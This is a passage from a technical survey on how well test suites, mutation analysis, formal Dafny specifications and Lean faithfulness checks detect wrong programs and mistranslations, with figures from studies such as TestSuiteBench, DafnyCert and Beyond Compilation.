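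*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 480 tests that developers had added or strengthened, each of which exposed a real bug. In 258 cases (54%), the new or strengthened test did not increase statement coverage, so the old suite had already been running the same code without detecting the bug.

### The two founding assumptions

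Mutation analysis is useful only if mutants are evidence about real errors. The argument for this rests on two assumptions from the late 1970s.

The competent-programmer assumption is that real errors are small. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation to Test the Functional Correctness of Programs*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues assume that if a competent programmer who understands the task well writes an incorrect program, it is "close" to a correct one.

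The second assumption is the coupling effect. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed in *Hints on Test Data Selection* that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. If so, auditors can make one change at a time and ignore the enormous number of possible combinations. In the leap-year example, a program with the changes from both A and C is wrong about 2024, so the test that catches A also catches the combination.

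The coupling assumption can fail when two errors cancel on the tested inputs, but the competent-programmer assumption seems more doubtful for language models. A model can produce a tidy program that solves the wrong problem. That program may differ greatly from the correct one, and a mutation score gives little reason to expect the tests to reject it. They may still reject it easily, since a program for the wrong problem tends to fail on ordinary inputs.

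### Do mutants stand in for real bugs?

Early evidence supported mutation analysis. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants made by mutation operators were similar to real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Using hand-planted errors to estimate how many errors remain undiscovered may therefore give inaccurate results.

Just and colleagues ran a much larger study on 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs, using about 230,000 mutants of the fixed versions. For each bug, they compared two test suites that differed only in one test that exposed the bug. If mutants are a good substitute for real bugs, the suite that catches the bug should also reject more mutants.

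The existing mutation operators produced a matching mutant for 73% of the bugs. Just and colleagues then read the code for the other 95. Stronger or additional operators, such as one that swaps two arguments of the same type, would have helped with 32 of them. For the remaining 63, more than one in six of all the bugs, they found no obvious operator that would produce a matching mutant.

Even where catching a bug was linked to rejecting more mutants, the link was weak for any single bug. When the bug-exposing test added no coverage, it rejected only two more mutants on average, so a suite can miss a serious bug and score almost the same as one that catches it. The experiment also shows only that tests that catch a bug usually reject extra mutants. A developer who writes a test to reject those mutants might choose an input that leaves the bug hidden.

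Just and colleagues studied more than 35,000 automatically generated test suites and found that mutation scores correlated with catching real bugs more strongly than statement coverage did. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) later found that the correlation was largely due to suite size, since larger suites catch more mutants and more real bugs, and that it was weak among suites of the same size. Size may be less of a confounder when models write the tests, since *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) found weak or negligible correlations between the size of such suites and their mutation scores. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults by how many tests failed and why, and classed only 9.92% of the mutants as strongly coupled to a fault.

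A few mutants that closely match real bugs can be enough to expose a missing test, so the method can be useful even when most mutants don't match. A low share of matching mutants is a bigger problem for estimating a rate, because mutants that have little to do with real bugs still count in the denominator, even if they are nine in ten of the total.

### Mutants written by language models

Fixed mutation operators make a narrow range of errors. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that they may produce too many simple arithmetic and logic bugs and too few errors in algorithms or data structures. A language model can make changes that depend on what the code means. In one example, Wang, Deng and colleagues' system SMART changed a call that counts a dataset's rows into one that counts its columns, a mistake that a programmer could easily make but no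 standard operator would produce.

SMART retrieves similar past bugs as examples, and Wang, Deng and colleagues also trained its models on mutants that had matched real bugs. They tested it on 1,991 real Java bugs by checking whether the tests that reveal a bug also reject mutants of the same code. The tests did so for 92.61% of the bugs with SMART, compared with 57.86% and 31.99% with two earlier systems based on language models. But SMART's mutants still typically behaved rather differently from the real bugs, with an average score of 38% on a similarity scale where 100% means that exactly the same tests fail on both.

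Those bugs were in code that people wrote. For auditing checks on AI outputs, the mutants should resemble the mistakes that models make by accident, and here the evidence is less favourable. *BugPilot* (2025) asked coding agents either to introduce a bug or to add a feature, and kept the feature attempts that broke existing behaviour. The deliberate bugs lacked variety and were typically far simpler than real-world ones. Models had the most trouble with the accidental bugs. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), a study of how students respond to faulty AI code, similarly describes its injected bugs as typically small and local.

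Mutants can make a test suite look better or worse than it is, since a bug that is hard to repair may still be easy to detect. In the QTestBench audit, suites for Qiskit tasks rejected models' natural errors far more often than mutants. An accidental error may spread through a whole program and break many tests, while a mutant changes one detail. Auditors need at least a small sample of natural errors to find out which way the bias goes.

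*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) uses a model differently, to write mutants that target weaknesses in a particular suite. It runs the survivors on EvalPlus, which has many more tests for the same Python problems. A survivor that fails there has a real fault that the original tests missed, so nobody has to check by hand whether it is equivalent to the original program. This is a good way to find gaps, but the share of mutants that survive does not estimate how often the suite accepts ordinary errors, because the model wrote the mutants to pass the suite.

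### TestSuiteBench

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) uses model-written mutants to score coding agents that write tests. Agents are given a detailed description of a command-line application and asked to write a complete test suite without seeing the application itself. The benchmark has 165 applications, all from ProgramBench, with an average of 74 mutants each.

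For each mutant, an algorithm pairs a section of the description with one reference test that checks it. A coding agent then edits the application so that it violates a requirement in that section and fails that test. A later step refines the edit so that other tests still pass. Egashira and colleagues dropped any mutant that passed its target test or failed more than 20% of the unrelated tests. In the final set, 73% of the mutants fail exactly one reference test.

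This construction avoids the equivalent-mutant problem because every mutant fails at least one reference test and so differs from the original on at least one input. However, a mutant may fail only on the literal values in that test. In one trial, a mutant of a database tool misbehaved only when the configuration contained the exact port numbers from the test. Egashira and colleagues therefore told the agent to change the underlying logic, and they removed hard-coded mutants in an audit.

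The score also needs protection from bad tests. A test that always fails would reject every mutant. Egashira and colleagues ran each generated suite three times on the reference application and discarded any test that failed or gave inconsistent results. Only the remaining tests counted towards the mutation score:

| Agent's model | Tests that pass on the reference | Mutation score | Mutants accepted |
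|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 44.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 80.7% |

Most of the tests were valid, but the suites missed many mutants. One mutant of a code-search tool ignored every file after the first. Sol's tests gave the tool only one file at a time and accepted the mutant, while Opus's tests gave it two and caught the error. Unclear descriptions don't seem to explain the low scores. When Sol could also run the reference application, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Pooling the suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini didn't help much either, and 41% of the mutants survived all three.

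The same agents were much better at writing the applications. Opus's implementations passed 91.8% of the reference tests. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify.

The 44.5% for Opus is closer to the chance that its suite misses one narrow fault than to the chance that it accepts a typical wrong program. The benchmark favours mutants that almost no test detects, and each mutant breaks a single requirement, whereas a real faulty implementation may break many. If a program broke five requirements, and the suite had an independent 44.5% chance of missing each one, it would accept the program less than 2% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure would probably be higher. The chance of missing one narrow fault is the relevant number when a program is nearly finished.

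### Near-miss database queries

Mutants can also help build a check. In text-to-SQL tasks, a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The usual check runs the model's query and the gold solution on one database and compares the results. A wrong query can return the same results by chance. If the question asks for people aged 34 or over, a query for people over 34 returns the same list unless someone in the database is 34. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a query that left out the required step of removing duplicates and passed because the database had no duplicates.

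Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, used near-miss queries to choose better test databases. They made these "neighbours" by changing one detail of each gold query at a time, such as a number, a comparison or a column name, and got an average of 94 per query. They then generated 1,000 random databases for each database layout, planting values close to the constants in the gold queries, such as 34 and 35. They went through the databases in turn and kept one only if a gold query and one of its neighbours returned different results on it, and no database already kept had separated that pair.

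The original databases failed to distinguish 5% of the neighbours from the gold query. The random databases reduced this to below 1%, and most of the remaining neighbours were equivalent to the gold query. An average of 42 databases per query was enough.

Zhong and colleagues then rescored 21 models on Spider, a text-to-SQL benchmark. On average, 6.5% of a model's queries passed on the original database but failed on the chosen set. They call this a false positive rate, but they divide by all queries, not only the wrong ones. For a model that is right 60% of the time, 6.5% of all queries would be about 16% of the wrong ones. That is about three times the 5% for neighbours, so the models' own mistakes seem to have been harder to catch. The comparison is rough, partly because the scoring ignored mistakes in constants, which many neighbours contain.

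Databases chosen this way can miss errors, because the neighbours exercise every part of the gold query but not necessarily every part of the model's query. *SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) instead had language models build databases from the question and the database layout, without the gold query. Requiring agreement on both the original and the new database lowered the accuracy of ten systems by roughly 3 to 14 percentage points. Some of that drop could be false rejections. Zhong and colleagues describe a sports database with a column for whether team A won. A generated database might record that A scored more points and still lost, so two queries that agree on any real data would disagree.

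A newer benchmark, *DatalogBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), also tests its inputs on mutants that were not used to choose them. It has models write programs in Datalog, a query language based on logical rules, and compares the outputs with those of gold solutions on held-out inputs. Three operators produced 1,521 mutants that compiled, and the inputs exposed 1,440 of them. Another 70 survived. An automatic check proved 13 of these equivalent and left 57 unresolved, so the false-acceptance rate on the mutants is between zero and 3.8%.

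However, the inputs had been chosen using the same three operators. With five new operators, 91 of 800 mutants survived, so the upper limit rises to about 11%. Nearly half of the survivors came from changes to comparison boundaries, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", the same weakness as in the age example. Any suite that developers improve by studying surviving mutants needs a similar retest, because its score on those mutants no longer shows how well it detects new ones.

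Li and colleagues also retested 3,434 model-written programs that the benchmark had accepted, using extra inputs on 58 tasks that had only one evaluation input when the retest was planned. On the extra inputs, 116 of the programs failed. Six were clearly wrong, and the other 110 failed on cases that the task description had left undefined or open to two readings. Depending on how many of those 110 are counted as wrong, the error rate among the retested programs was between 0.2% and 3.4%, excluding any errors that the extra inputs also missed.

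## Finding wrong programs that satisfy a formal specification

A formal specification, like a test suite, can omit part of the intended behaviour. A program that gets that part wrong will still pass verification, even though the proof covers every permitted input.

Much of the research on such gaps uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In Dafny, a precondition (marked `requires`) specifies what must be true of the inputs, and a postcondition (marked `ensures`) specifies what must be true of the output. Programmers often add loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. The verifier needs them as steps in its proof.

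### A bug that IronFleet's proof did not rule out

In *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues developed a method for building distributed systems, which run across several computers, and proving them correct. One of their systems handles requests from clients. A client that gets no reply may send its request again, so the system must recognise duplicates to avoid, for example, taking the same payment twice. IronFleet's program recognised duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) report in *DafnyCert* that researchers who later studied the system wrote a small patch that turned off the duplicate check, and the patched system still passed verification.

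The original program had no such bug, so the gap did no harm at first. But the verifier will not catch the bug if somebody introduces it while editing the program, or if a language model includes it in a new program written to the same specification.

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can prove a specification correct, so it borrows techniques from software testing. Silva and colleagues report that *IronSpec* found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and that each bug allowed an incorrect program to verify. One of its techniques replaces a specification with a slightly stronger one. If the program still verifies, the original specification required less than the program does, and a person can decide whether to add the extra requirement. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) reports that this technique exposed two faults when applied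 to 14 Dafny methods.

### Keeping the input and changing the output

Another way to test a specification is to pair an input with a wrong output and check whether the specification allows the pair. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) did this for simple Python exercises that other researchers had translated into Dafny. Each exercise has three tests with known right answers. Lahiri's tool first checks that the specification accepts the right answer. It then alters the answer in up to five ways, such as flipping true to false, adding a random amount to a number or dropping an element from a list. The specification's completeness score is the share of altered answers that it rejects.

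One exercise asks for the elements that two arrays have in common. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], these are 4 and 5. GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring that every element of the result appear in both arrays and that none appear twice. This rules out [6], but it allows [4] or [5] alone, because it doesn't require the result to contain every shared element. The specification scored 0.6, although human annotators had labelled it strong.

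Lahiri's tool could process 64 of the 153 specifications. With a few exceptions, those the annotators had labeled strong scored above 0.66 and those labeled weak scored below it. One exception, labeled strong, was for a method that should return the largest difference between any two elements of a list, but it also accepted any larger number. In three other tasks, the specification seemed to reject the right answer, but the mistake was in the test, which in one case gave the cube of 5 as 25.

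The score can make a specification look stronger than it is. Lahiri counts an altered answer as rejected when the verifier can't prove that it meets the specification, but the verifier may have failed to find a proof that exists. Lahiri argues that this is unlikely, since the verifier has just proved an almost identical claim about the right answer.

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use altered outputs to train language models to write specifications. They run an existing program to get its real outputs, and ask a language model for wrong outputs that a careless specification might allow. Their example is a program that finds the largest number in a list and returns −1 if the list is empty. The weaker specification below covers only non-empty lists and requires a result at least as large as every element. The stronger one also covers empty lists, and requires the result for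 a non-empty list to be in the list.

| Input | Real output | Altered output | Weaker specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The scores are 1/4 and 3/4. The weaker specification's precondition excludes empty lists, so it permits any output in the last row. This should count against it only if the task could involve someone supplying an empty list. The method also treats the program's real output as the right answer, so it can show that a specification describes the program loosely, but not that the program is wrong.

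In training, half of the maximum reward depends on the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects, and the model gets this half only if the program verifies. When Huang and colleagues dropped the verification requirement for one model, its specifications rejected more altered outputs (29.4% instead of 22.2%), but its programs verified less often than before this training. With the full reward, their largest model's score rose from 18.2% to 24.3% on a benchmark they had not trained on. The share of this model's specifications that Dafny could prove at least as strong as a reference specification also rose, from 2.9% to 5.9%. This is more convincing evidence because, unlike the score, it doesn't rely on the altered outputs used in the reward.

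A perfect score does not prove that a specification is complete. Huang and colleagues describe a method that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. One specification guaranteed that the method would find a matching item at the start of the list, but not further down. The specification rejected five of the eight altered outputs. The three it missed all had the match later in the list, and without them it would have scored 100%.

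These scores are for single outputs, not whole programs. A program must meet the specification on every permitted input, so one inadmissible output makes it fail. A specification is therefore likely to accept a larger share of wrong outputs than of wrong programs.

### Keeping the specification and changing the program

Amaral and colleagues use mutation analysis with a specification in place of the test suite. Their tool, MutDafny, runs the verifier on each mutant against the unchanged specification. They adapted 30 of the tool's 40 mutation operators from tools for other languages and derived the other ten from bug fixes in public Dafny projects.

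MutDafny generated 118,458 mutants from 794 programs. The verifier rejected 76,517 and accepted 30,459, and the rest did not compile or ran out of time. The average mutation score per program was 82%. The score for all mutants pooled together was 72% (76,517 of 106,976), so programs with many mutants tended to have lower scores.

Many of the accepted mutants were not wrong. Amaral and colleagues picked 24 files at random and inspected all 284 surviving mutants in methods with postconditions, which took one person eight hours:

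| Result of inspection | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Points to a real weakness in the specification | 77 | 27% |
| Equivalent to the original program | 157 | 55% |
| Unresolved | 50 | 18% |

Between 27% and 45% of these survivors were wrong programs, depending on how the unresolved cases are counted. The 77 mutants revealed only five weak specifications. One was for the shared-elements exercise that Lahiri had examined. Deleting the code that adds elements to the result left a program that always returns an empty list, which still passed verification. Another was for a method that inserts a value into a search tree. The specification required the result to be a valid search tree but did not require it to contain the new value, so a program that inserts nothing would pass.

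The number of surviving mutants is a poor measure of how serious a gap is. Only two of the 77 survivors passed the shared-elements specification, even though it accepts an empty list every time. Another 27 passed a specification for summing common divisors.

Rejections are ambiguous too, because the verifier rejects a program whenever it can't complete the proof. A small change inside a loop may break a loop invariant even though the final output would still satisfy the postcondition. A specification can therefore reject every mutant and still accept a very different wrong program.

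### Proving that a specification is strong or weak

Silva and colleagues replace mutation scores with certificates, which are proofs or counterexamples that anyone can recheck by running Dafny. They start from the set of outputs that a specification allows. Write $P$ for the precondition, $X_P$ for the set of inputs that satisfy it and $Q(x, y)$ for the postcondition on input $x$ and output $y$. The specification $S$ then admits the outputs

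$$A_S(x) = \{\, y : Q(x, y) \,\}.$$

The size of this set determines how they classify the specification. The examples are for a program that should return the square of a whole number $x$:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | $X_P$ is not empty, and $A_S(x)$ has exactly one element for every $x$ in $X_P$ | the output equals $x^2$ |
| Weak | $A_S(x)$ has more than one element for some $x$ in $X_P$ | the output is at least 0 |
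| Vacuous | $X_P$ is empty | the precondition requires $x$ to be both positive and negative |
| Infeasible | $A_S(x)$ is empty for some $x$ in $X_P$ | the output equals $x^2$ and is below 100 (impossible for $x = 10$) |

Any program verifies against a vacuous specification, and none verifies against an infeasible one. The definitions apply only to deterministic programs, since a single program that makes random choices could give two different outputs for the same input.

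To prove that a specification is strong, Silva and colleagues generate a small extra program called a harness. It calls the original method twice on two copies of the same input, and Dafny has to prove that the two results are equal. This seems trivial, because a deterministic program always gives the same result. But when Dafny reasons about a call, it uses only the specification of the called method and ignores the code inside. It therefore has to prove that any two outputs allowed by the specification are equal:

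$$\text{for all } x \in X_P \text{ and all } y_1, y_2: \quad Q(x, y_1) \text{ and } Q(x, y_2) \implies y_1 = y_2.$$

If the proof succeeds, $A_S(x)$ has at most one element. It also has at least one, the original program's output, because that program verifies. To guard against vacuous specifications, the checker also has Dafny try to prove a false statement at the end of the harness. If Dafny can prove it, the assumptions contradict each other and the certificate is invalid. Dafny might miss a contradiction, so Silva and colleagues still have to assume that the precondition is satisfiable.

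A failed proof settles nothing. In one example, the specification fixed every element of a list, but Dafny needed a hint before it would conclude that two lists with equal elements are equal. To prove that a specification is weak, DafnyCert, the tool that produces the certificates, looks for a second program:

1. Generate up to 200 inputs that satisfy the precondition, and record the original program's outputs.
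2. Mutate the program and keep the mutants that verify against the unchanged specification.
3. Run those mutants on the same inputs until one gives a different output.
4. Save that mutant and the input as a certificate, and check both again with Dafny.

The certificate shows that the specification accepts two different outputs for the same input. A mutant counts only if it visibly behaves differently, so nobody has to inspect mutants for equivalence.

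AddMinimumRungs, from a benchmark called VeriEquivBench, shows how weak a specification can be. The task gives the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a climber can take, and asks for the smallest number of rungs to add so that the climber can reach the top. The preconditions are sensible. They require at least one rung, positive heights in increasing order and a step of at least 1. But the only postcondition is that the result must not be negative, so this alternative program verifies:

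```dafny
method AddMinimumRungs_alternative(rungs: array<int>, dist: int)
  returns (result: int)
  // same preconditions as the original
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

DafnyCert's certificate uses a ladder with one rung, at height 463, and a longest step of 1. The original program correctly returns 462, because the climber needs a rung at every height from 1 to 462. The alternative program returns 0. VeriEquivBench had labelled this specification strong.

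### What the certificates revealed

Silva and colleagues applied DafnyCert to 3,910 methods from VeriEquivBench (programming problems translated from the website LeetCode) and Dafny-Synthesis (the exercises Lahiri had examined). It certified 91.3% of them automatically. For the other 340, they wrote four certificates by hand, and an AI agent wrote the rest for about $90. The agent's certificates are as trustworthy as the others because all must pass the same checker, which confirms that the original program and specification are unchanged and that the proof contains no unproved assumptions.

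Of the specifications, 587 were strong and 3,323 were weak. VeriEquivBench includes many specifications that are meant to be weak, so these counts don't reflect how common weak specifications naturally are.

The results also show that mutation scores can be unreliable for individual specifications. Of the methods that DafnyCert could score but not certify, 32 had specifications with a perfect mutation score, but 21 of those specifications were weak. Of the 72 strong specifications in the same group, 61 scored below 100% because of equivalent mutants. These cases were unusually hard, so mutation scores would probably be more reliable on ordinary ones. Silva and colleagues also tested ProofPulse, a tool that classifies a specification as strong if the proof uses every line of the program. Of the 805 specifications it classified as strong, 393 were weak, because a proof can use a line without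 fixing the output.

One very crude mutation operator in DafnyCert replaces the whole body of a method with default outputs, such as zero or an empty list. In a sample with 431 weak specifications, this operator alone exposed 69% of them, while generating only 0.6% of the mutants that the full set of operators would.

In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) used this kind of check to screen a benchmark of 250 competition problems that they had translated into Dafny. No placeholder program verified, and neither did any program that returned a constant or empty output, in the 234 cases where that check applied. But a review by a language model found that 14 specifications still needed corrections. One draft, for example, described a set of chosen objects as a list without forbidding duplicates, an error that a constant output is unlikely to expose.

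Breen and colleagues then ran verified solutions on the original contest tests. Of 127 solutions to easy and medium problems, 38 passed, and the other 89 ran out of time or memory. None failed with a wrong answer, which is some evidence that the specifications were sound. It's not conclusive, because the 89 might have given wrong answers if they had finished. A program that is too slow is also wrong if the task includes a time limit, but these specifications generally did not limit running time.

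### Checking the labels "strong" and "weak"

Many researchers use benchmark labels to evaluate tools that write or assess specifications. Silva and colleagues' certificates can be used to audit those labels like any other check. In the table below, the label "strong" counts as acceptance and the certificate is the reference judgment. For VeriEquivBench, the table includes only single-method files, because the benchmark labels whole files. The false-acceptance and false-rejection rates are calculated from Silva and colleagues' counts.

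| Source of labels | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | Wrong share among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (Dafny-Synthesis) | 19 of 51 (37%) | 1 of 167 (0.6%) | 19 of 185 (10%) |
| Language model (VeriEquivBench) | 252 of 1,339 (19%) | 88 of 195 (45%) | 252 of 359 (70.2%) |

Of the specifications labeled "strong", 70.2% were in fact weak in VeriEquivBench, compared with only 10% in Dafny-Synthesis. The Dafny-Synthesis figure was lower even though the human annotators missed a larger share of the weak specifications there, because most of its specifications were strong and there were few weak ones to mislabel.

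The VeriEquivBench labels are poor because they were based on how each specification was produced, not on a judgment of the specification itself. A language model first translated each task into a specification, which was labeled "strong". It then wrote a verified program with its own specification, which was labeled "weak". Silva and colleagues reviewed ten of the 88 specifications labeled "weak" but certified strong, and all ten matched the task description. For five of those ten tasks, the specification labeled "strong" had no postcondition.

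### Relying on one kind of mutant

Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, measured how much the choice of mutants affects whether a set of postconditions is judged complete. They collected 420 Python and Java methods from 121 real projects and asked five language models to write postconditions for them. Their platform checks these postconditions while a method's tests run, rather than proving them. A set of postconditions counts as complete if it holds for the original method and fails for every mutant.

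Few sets of postconditions met this standard. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote postconditions that held for the original method 63% of the time, but only a third of those were complete. In one typical failure, the postconditions for a function that measures the distance between two points required only that the result be a non-negative decimal number and be zero exactly when the points are the same. A mutant that started the sum of squares at one instead of zero satisfied these postconditions, even though it gave wrong distances for different points.

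Zhang and Zhai used two kinds of mutants, one made with fixed operators and the other written by a language model. To see whether one kind would have been enough, they judged completeness with one kind and then tried the other on the sets that had looked complete. The table gives the share of those sets that turned out to be incomplete, averaged over the five models. The ranges cover three settings, in which the models saw the code, its description or both.

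| Mutants used to judge completeness | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed operators only | 16–31% | 19–20% |
| Model-written only | 11–21% | 7–9% |

When only fixed operators were used to make mutants, about a fifth of the sets judged complete were actually incomplete. Model-written mutants did better, especially on Java, but still missed gaps that fixed operators exposed. The Python averages are not very reliable because they give equal weight to weak models that wrote very few complete sets. For GPT-5, which wrote the most complete sets, the share wrongly judged complete was 11–18% with fixed operators only and 4–19% with model-written mutants only. These figures are all minimums, because a set can reject both kinds of mutants and still have a gap.

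### When a unique output is the wrong goal

DafnyCert tests whether a specification allows exactly one output, but an audit must check whether it allows any wrong ones. Write $R(x)$ for the set of right answers to input $x$. A specification allows a wrong program if $A_S(x)$ contains something outside $R(x)$ for some permitted input. It excludes some correct programs if $R(x)$ contains something outside $A_S(x)$. When there is only one right answer, a specification that allows two outputs must allow a wrong one, so a certificate of weakness proves that a wrong program can pass. When a task has several right answers, the certificate doesn't prove this, because both outputs may be right.

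The shared-elements exercise has several, because it does not say what order the elements should be in. Here is how four possible specifications would fare on it, with the outputs they allow for the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10]:

| Specification (no repeats in the result) | Outputs allowed | Class | Accepts wrong programs? | Rejects correct programs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only shared elements | [ ], [4], [5], [4, 5], [5, 4] | weak | yes | no |
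| Exactly the shared elements, in any order | [4, 5], [5, 4] | weak | no | no |
| Exactly the shared elements, in ascending order | [4, 5] | strong | no | yes |
| Exactly the elements found in only one array, in ascending order | [3, 6, 7, 10] | strong | yes | yes |

The second specification is the right one, and Lahiri recommends it as the repair for this exercise, as do Amaral and colleagues. It would still be weak under DafnyCert's definitions, and making it strong would mean imposing an order that the task does not require.

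Some of the specifications that DafnyCert certified as weak may be like this. To certify eight of the weak Dafny-Synthesis specifications, it needed mutation operators that Silva and colleagues had added, and nearly all of these eight depended on operators that swap list elements or the two parts of a joined list. The alternative programs may therefore have returned the right elements in a different order. Silva and colleagues say that a certificate of weakness shows a label to be wrong only if the task description determines a single behaviour. The 19 and 252 mislabelled specifications are therefore upper limits on how many of these certificates show a wrong program passing, though the certificate for a specification like the one for AddMinimumRungs certainly does.

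The fourth specification is strong, but it states the wrong task, so every program it accepts is wrong. Silva and colleagues found a real case in Dafny-Synthesis, where human annotators had labelled a specification weak and DafnyCert certified it as strong. On inspection, the specification did determine a single output for each input, but not the output that the task description asked for, so the annotators had been right to object to it.

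Auditors could adapt the two-copy harness to tasks with several right answers by letting the two results differ in whatever ways the task allows. For the shared-elements exercise, Dafny would have to prove that the two results contain the same elements, and the second specification would pass. No version of the harness can detect the fourth specification's error, because the harness never uses the task description. A person can often judge a certificate of weakness quickly, because it is just one input and two outputs. For example, anyone who knows the ladder task can see that 0 is wrong.

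## Checking whether a formal statement says what was meant

A specification can allow exactly one output for every input and still describe the wrong task. Similarly, someone can translate a statement from ordinary language into Lean and have Lean accept a proof, even though the formal theorem isn't the one they meant. Researchers call a translation faithful if it means the same as the original. Lean can't check faithfulness because its input contains only the formal statement and the proof, not the original.

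### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

In words, the extreme value theorem is that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints.) Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three Lean translations. In each of them, $K$ is a compact set and $f$ is a function that is continuous on $K$:

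| Version | Further assumption | Conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $K$ is not empty | there is an $x$ in $K$ such that, for every $y$ in $K$, $f(y) \le f(x)$ | true and faithful |
| B | none | the same as in A | false if $K$ is empty |
| C | $K$ is not empty | for every $y$ in $K$, there is an $x$ in $K$ such that $f(y) \le f(x)$ | trivially true (take $x = y$) |

All three statements compile, which shows only that they are well-formed Lean. Trying to prove them would reveal the error in B, because B has no proof, but not the error in C, which has a very short proof.

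B is the most literal translation. The informal sentence doesn't require the set to be non-empty, because mathematicians take that for granted. A faithful translation may have to add a condition the original left out.

To compare ways of catching such errors, Mohammad and Sheikh altered Lean statements by fixed rules, such as swapping quantifiers or dropping an assumption. They set the methods to reject about 3% of faithful statements (2% for compiling) and counted how many altered statements each one accepted:

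| Method | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Compile the statement | 89% |
| Try to prove it | 59% |
| Translate it back into ordinary language and compare | 41% |
| Ask a language model whether it is faithful | 37% |
| Compare its logical consequences with those expected | 10% |

In the last method, which is their own, a language model proposes statements that should follow from the theorem or imply it, and Lean tries to prove each link. But any two true theorems imply each other, because a proof of either one also proves that the other implies it. A and C are therefore equivalent by this test. The method can distinguish them only because the proof search stops after 30 seconds, so it may get worse as provers improve. The errors in this comparison are also artificial, like mutants, so the rates may differ for real translations.

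### Having experts and models compare the two

The most direct method is to read the original statement and its formal translation side by side. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this on 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. A translation was accepted if it compiled and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The paper's own translation agent, which can use Lean's error messages, produced 198 translations that compiled, and the two judges accepted 131 of them.

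People then audited the judges' decisions:

| Translations audited | Reviewers | Accepted and confirmed faithful | Rejected and confirmed unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the agent's accepted translations | one expert | 67 of 70 | not covered |
| All of the agent's translations that compiled but that the judges rejected | three, blinded, by majority | not covered | 54 of 67 |
| Translations of 60 random statements by Aristotle, another Lean system (one missing) | three, blinded, by majority | 44 of 46 | 10 of 13 |

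In total, people confirmed 111 of the 116 accepted translations, so the wrong share is about 4%. The false-acceptance rate is harder to estimate. In the Aristotle sample, only six compiled translations were unfaithful, and the judges accepted two of them. For the agent, people found three errors in 70 accepted translations. At that rate, about six of all 131 accepted translations would be wrong. The judges caught another 54 unfaithful translations, so the false-acceptance rate is around 9%. The language-model filter in FaithSieve did much worse, accepting 13 of 20 unfaithful statements, although the statements and models were different.

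The human verdicts contain errors too. Zhang and colleagues report that a majority of reviewers accepted at least three translations that Lean later showed to be unfaithful. Two of these were among the 13 rejected translations that the reviewers had called faithful. One had dropped the assumption $a \le b$, without which the statement is false.

Some errors are hard to see because they depend on definitions in Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib. One textbook statement is that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation looks word-for-word, but when a matrix has no inverse, Mathlib defines its inverse to be the zero matrix. So the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, and Gemini gave it 10.

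The judges' rejections become less informative as translators improve. When GPT-5.2 alone graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54 that compiled. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found translation errors in only four of them. Opus was reviewing some of its own translations, and this kind of review missed about one error in six in a test against human verdicts. But GPT-5.2 certainly made some mistakes, because it gave different grades to the two translations in nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent.

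### Translating back into ordinary language

People who can't read Lean can still check a translation into Lean if a model turns it back into ordinary language. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for students in a linear algebra course. The system translates each step of a student's ordinary-language proof into Lean, tries to prove it and shows the student what the Lean statement means. The model that translates back is given only the Lean code and any error message. If it were also given the student's proof, it might describe what the student meant instead of what the Lean code means.

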